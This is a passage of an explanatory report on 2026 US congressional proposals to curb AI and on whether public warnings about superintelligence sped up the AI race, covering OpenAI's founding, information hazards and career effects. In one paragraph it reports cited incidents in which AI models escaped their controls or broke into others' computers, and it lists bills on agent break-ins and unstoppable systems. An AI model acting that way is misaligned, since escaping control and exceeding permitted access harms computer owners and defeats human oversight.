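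By the end of 2026, members of Congress had proposed AI laws in response to at least four concerns: that AI could cause a catastrophe, that AI agents would break into computers, that data centres would raise electricity bills, and that workers would lose their jobs. The table lists some of the measures that Crowell & Moring describe, grouped by the main problem each addresses.

| Measure | Main concern | Progress by early December 2026 |
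|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Extinction and loss of control | Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophe caused by frontier AI | 11 co-sponsors from both parties; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that humans cannot shut down | Ted Lieu, a Democrat, plans to push for it |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Break-ins by AI agents | Proposed by a Republican and a Democrat |
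| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Building permits and energy costs, including those of data centres | Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Jobs | Introduced by senators of both parties |
| Local ballot measures | Data centres | Voters passed more than 40 |

The measures that had made the most progress concerned buildings and energy, as Leicht might have predicted. But extinction was still on the agenda. The FRONTIER Act would address it by letting the commerce secretary suspend development of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Obernolte introduced the bill in June, before the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so neither can have caused it. Trump had also signed an order that month inviting developers to show the government new models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar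 Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September, two weeks after Coxon's warning. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be shut down. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies supported it, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

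The demand clearly came from the fear of extinction, but Sanders's office justified it with more familiar evidence. It cited incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their controls or entered other people's computers, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Ten House members from both parties had cited similar incidents in calling for faster action. That month some House Democrats also asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Politicians could cite the incidents as evidence and use the warnings about extinction to explain why they might matter. Either alone probably would not have produced the same bill.

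Politicians made new demands after further warnings in November. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the industry would have to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang offered no remedy, Common Dreams reported. Politicians proposed one the same day, with Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and saying that this could not wait until 2027. They could do this without a plan from Wang because a bill already existed. But Ansari and Sanders may have used the post to promote a policy they already supported, and it is not known to have changed any legislator's mind.

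It was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support the ban, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. Sanders was asking them to address other concerns alongside extinction. In November, he called in a single sentence for the new majority to pass a national moratorium on data centres, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

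## Effects on careers and on the race to build AI

Warnings about superintelligence can speed up its development, although the politicians who want to ban it hope that warnings will slow it down. Explaining why AI might kill everyone requires explaining how powerful it might become. Frightened listeners may conclude that nobody should build it, but ambitious ones may conclude that it would be the most valuable invention in history, or that they should build it before somebody worse does. For years, this risk was one of the main reasons people in the field kept quiet. In the waiting model, speeding up development raises h, the rate at which the chance to act disappears.

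Warning the public about AI existential risk can lead people to work on safety, leave an AI company or abandon a degree, so the effects on careers may be helpful or harmful.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. A blueprint for a hydrogen bomb is one example, but a general idea can also be hazardous. A skilled physicist who learns that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the details. Learning that somebody else has built one also helps, because it shows that the project is possible.

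Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" for the harm that can come from pointing to an idea that is already public. Someone who wants to hurt people has many possible methods and may not know which is best. If experts keep discussing how to defend against viruses, he may conclude that viruses are a promising weapon. A warning can therefore do harm even if anyone could have found the same facts online.

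But secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a best-seller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom accepted that studying existential risk might do more harm than good, but he hoped it would help on balance.

The early history of the atomic bomb illustrates both problems. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. The letter helped start the American research that became the Manhattan Project, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

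Einstein's letter is a closer comparison for AI than Bostrom's attacker, because most people who start AI companies do not want to hurt anyone. They may accept nearly everything in the warning and still think the world would be safer if they built the technology first.

### How fear helped to start OpenAI

In early 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he argued for regulation, but admitted that the more one thinks about what to do, "the less possible it seems".

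Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit. A month later he described its mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the project was under way.

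Musk was particularly afraid of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won. In a later message, listed by The Tech Emails Files, his colleagues said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

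Musk gave a similar account in court in April 2026. He testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). He had thought Page was not taking the danger seriously. In his view, Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk also said he had taken his fears to President Obama in 2015 (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

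His testimony calls for some caution. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages on the grounds that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so he had a reason to describe its origins as noble. The emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them at the time, although the public can read only those released through the lawsuit or in OpenAI's own blog posts.

Fear of AI also helped OpenAI hire. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers, Altman reported that the recruits were not worried, because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The founding researchers earned $275,000 a year, plus a small share in Y Combinator's investments. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI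 laboratory.

OpenAI relied on money as well as ideals, raising the founding team's pay by $100,000 the day after the launch. Musk thought its stated purpose also mattered. Michigan Public (2026) reported his testimony that being a nonprofit gave OpenAI "the moral high ground" and "a halo effect".

Some people who feared AI objected immediately. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published six days after OpenAI's launch, criticised the plan to spread AI as widely as possible. In its fable, leaders who fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons send every household instructions for building one, and disaster follows. Somebody forwarded the post to Musk. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that the company could share less as it got closer to building AI. He said that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped recruitment, and Musk answered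 "Yup".

Musk's donations show how fear of AI can lead one person to fund both safety research and a new AI laboratory. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on the dangers, at a time when MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million. He later gave OpenAI at least $38 million. Some of OpenAI's work was safety research, so it would be too simple to call the first gift helpful and the second harmful.

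### Would somebody else have built it?

Warnings about AI clearly helped to inspire OpenAI. Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start it. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI or something like it would have existed if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had kept quiet.

Altman's memories support both answers. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project. If few respectable people would discuss AGI, OpenAI may have depended on a handful who had taken the warnings seriously. But *Superintelligence* came out the same year, so Altman may have wanted to build AGI before he read it.

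DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, before Bostrom's book came out, so the book cannot have caused that. Alton writes that Yudkowsky helped introduce them to their first funder, so earlier warnings, or at least the people giving them, may have contributed. Nobody knows whether the founders would have found the money elsewhere.

Large companies were investing heavily in AI anyway. The emails show Google, Facebook and Apple competing for the same researchers OpenAI wanted. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, and in 2021 Google announced a conversational model but was slow to release it. Without OpenAI, some company would probably still have built something like ChatGPT, but perhaps later or with less publicity, which might have given its rivals less reason to hurry. The warnings may well have brought the race forward,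 but nobody can say by how many years.

Safety concerns have also contributed to the founding of newer laboratories. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk launched xAI in 2023, the same year he signed the letter calling for a pause, and according to Axios he acknowledged in court that it is a for-profit company. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build the technology it is named after. In the 2024 survey of safety experts reported by Transformer, the researcher Daniel Filan said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses people who warn about AI of doing their best to accelerate it.

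OpenAI's origins are one of the best examples for people who want to wait for a plan before warning the public. Altman believed that the danger was real and that nobody could stop AI, so he planned to build it first. Someone who had also heard of a workable way to stop everyone might have acted differently. But Musk approached the president and Altman called for regulation. Even people who have a political remedy in mind may start a company in case the remedy fails.

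### Doubts inside the field

Some people in AI safety came to regret how the subject had spread. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 "death with dignity" post wrote that telling people about the risk had at first seemed likely to help safe AI more than unsafe AI. The commenter was no longer sure that it had, and was "moderately pessimistic about future efforts that aren't carefully targeted". Faster progress leaves less time for alignment research, and earlier attempts to attract talent did not obviously make up for the lost time.

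The commenter also cited the campaign around *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny killer drones. Most of the alignment people the commenter had spoken to considered the campaign a mistake. They thought it had not clearly delayed anything and had probably alienated the military, which might run the first project to reach human-level AI.

Suppose that without public warnings, 100 alignment researchers would have 20 years to work, or 2,000 researcher-years. If warnings tripled the number of researchers but halved the time, the field would have 3,000 researcher-years. It could still be worse off, because some work has to be done in order. If a solution needs 12 years of experiments, each of which depends on the last, no number of researchers can finish it in ten.

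Another commenter that year used John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, as an example of how outreach could go wrong. The commenter suggested that a safety group might recruit him and that he might then become so interested that he started an AGI company a few years later. Carmack was already working on AGI when the comment was written, but nobody in the discussion gave evidence that an attempt to recruit him for safety had led him to it. The commenter still thought that approaching him had been a good idea.

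When MIRI explained its new communications strategy in 2024, one reader was surprised, having long assumed that it would be a nightmare if a tenth of the population learned about superintelligence, because development would speed up. The reader had even declined to help somebody write a book about AI safety for the public. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute had also long avoided saying too much about how powerful AI could become, for fear that others would get excited and develop it faster. Many there now believed that AI had attracted so much energy and attention that staying quiet could no longer help. The reader deferred to MIRI but remained apprehensive.

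Others in the field think the early warnings did more good than harm. A contributor to an effective altruist forum argued that if Yudkowsky had never written about AI, there might hardly be a safety community, so catastrophe would be more likely, though it would come later. The contributor was less comfortable with *Superintelligence*, because a popular book reaches careless readers as well as careful ones.

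### People who went into safety work

The University of Oxford's *AI* describes the good that Bostrom's book did. The book had sold more than 250,000 copies, and dozens of people had said publicly that it changed how they saw the risk. One reader wrote that it "makes me want to change fields" and work on controlling AI. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had committed almost $115 million to reducing the risks from advanced AI since 2015, and its chief executive said the book had helped convince him.

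Oxford wrote this account for a national assessment of British research, so it had an incentive to emphasise the book's benefits. The account mentions OpenAI as a partner in safety research but does not list the company's founding among the book's effects. It also leaves out whether the reader who wanted to change fields did so.

Warnings almost certainly bring people into the field. John Sherman, for example, became a campaigner after he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article. By the estimate discussed earlier, the field nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025. But ChatGPT appeared at the start of that period and donors were offering more jobs, so it is hard to say how many newcomers came because of a book, article or video.

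Surveys give only a partial answer. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed more than 200 people who worked on long-term risks, including AI, or seemed likely to. Respondents credited a mixture of books, websites, local groups and friends. Someone might read about AI risk, discuss it with a friend for a year, and apply for a job after a conference, so it is not obvious which of these led her to apply.

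The survey also left out people who read the same books and went to build AI instead. To measure the overall effect, somebody would have to ask everyone who read a particular book or took an introductory course where they were working five years later. Even then, the answers might be hard to classify, because a safety researcher at Anthropic may make its models less dangerous and also easier to sell.

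Jan Leike helped to lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence until May 2024, when he resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. His resignation gave the public a useful warning, but OpenAI lost an experienced safety researcher to one of its main competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI shortly before Leike, went on to forecast the effects of AI at a nonprofit.

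Neither man needed a best-seller to learn about the risk, and neither did Jacob Coxon, who trained models at two of the leading companies before he resigned. These departures are good evidence that insiders can become effective public messengers, but weak evidence that public warnings cause insiders to leave. Public interest may still make leaving easier, since an engineer who resigns in protest now has a better chance of being heard.

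### Students who left and people who stopped saving

The student who told Forbes she might not live to graduate from MIT left the university and became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. The same article described a Harvard student who had left to work at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. His brother, roommate and girlfriend, who shared many of his ideas about the future, had also taken leave from Harvard but had gone to OpenAI.

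Some of these decisions have causes other than fear of extinction. Nikola Jurkovic, who later wrote the Thanksgiving letter, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career, every year at college is a year lost from a short working life. Someone who believes this has a reason to leave university even if they expect humanity to be safe. Ambitious students were also leaving to join technology companies long before many people feared superintelligence.

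Surveys of young people about AI have mostly focused on jobs. A 2024 survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates, which Jurkovic co-wrote, found that half were concerned that AI would harm their job prospects. In the national Harvard Youth Poll in late 2025, 59 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Students with this concern may change degrees, or they may stay on the same course and remain worried.

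Some people have stopped planning for old age. Nate Soares told the Atlantic in 2025 that he did not put money into a retirement account because he did not expect the world to be around. This is consistent with his forecast, but he is one of the most pessimistic people in the field, so his decision is weak evidence of how someone outside it would act after reading his book.

Almost all the evidence that warnings about extinction have changed ordinary people's education or savings is anecdotal. Universities could find out more by asking students why they are taking leave, with fear of extinction, fear of unemployment and a good job offer listed as separate answers. Pension providers could ask a similar question of young customers who stop contributing.

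Some of these decisions are easier to reverse than others. A student on leave can often go back if superintelligence does not arrive. A person who saves nothing between the ages of 25 and 40 loses 15 years of contributions and the growth on them. Campaigners can't control what every reader does, but they can avoid treating these choices as proof of sincerity or admiring people for making them.

### Does one more warning still speed up the race?

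The argument that warnings about AI speed up its development was strongest when few people with money or power took AGI seriously. In 2015 a single book could change what a rich person decided to build. By late 2026 Anthropic had sold shares to the public, presidents were arguing about superintelligence, and the leading companies were openly competing to build it. An investor with a billion dollars to spend on AI already knows that it might be powerful, so one more article about extinction would tell him very little.

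Bostrom's point about attention still applies, though, because governments may know that superintelligence is possible without having decided to pursue it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. President Trump already wanted to go faster, so the warnings did not cause his fear of losing the race, but they might cause that fear in a less committed leader.

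Most countries could not afford to train a frontier model from scratch. A government that came to fear falling behind might instead subsidise data centres, buy a stake in an AI company or steal a finished model. Each could make an international halt harder to negotiate, since more governments would have something to lose.

Warnings about AI might also attract investors, since the same claims that frighten readers could persuade them to buy shares. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He warned that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade and argued that the United States had to build it before China did. He then started an investment fund to profit from the growth of AI.

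The largest group affected is probably students and engineers who have not yet chosen an employer. A warning may persuade some of them that AI is the most important thing to work on, and they may then join AI companies, which can usually offer more jobs and better pay than safety nonprofits. People who recruit on campuses could reduce this problem by recommending specific jobs and courses instead of only telling students that AI matters.

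The history also suggests that people have applied the acceleration argument to the wrong audience. Musk and Altman were wealthy and well connected, and Einstein's letter went to a president. Most people who learn about superintelligence from the evening news cannot start a laboratory, but they can vote for candidates who want to stop one. Private briefings for officials and executives may therefore carry a greater risk of acceleration than a television programme does, even though cautious people usually prefer them. *Superintelligence* is a difficult case because it reached both the powerful and the general public.

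The effect on the race also depends on what the speaker emphasises. Saying "whoever builds this first will rule the world" encourages a race, while saying "whoever builds this will lose control of it" gives even a selfish government a reason to hold back, if it believes the claim. *Information Hazards* argues that the leading country in an arms race can sometimes make itself safer by going slower, because its discoveries leak and moving faster may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner.

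No wording of the warning can guarantee that people who hear it will want to stop developing superintelligence. According to the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, Bostrom himself has since published a paper that leans towards going ahead. Bostrom still believed that superintelligence could cause human extinction, but he thought people should weigh this danger against the benefits.
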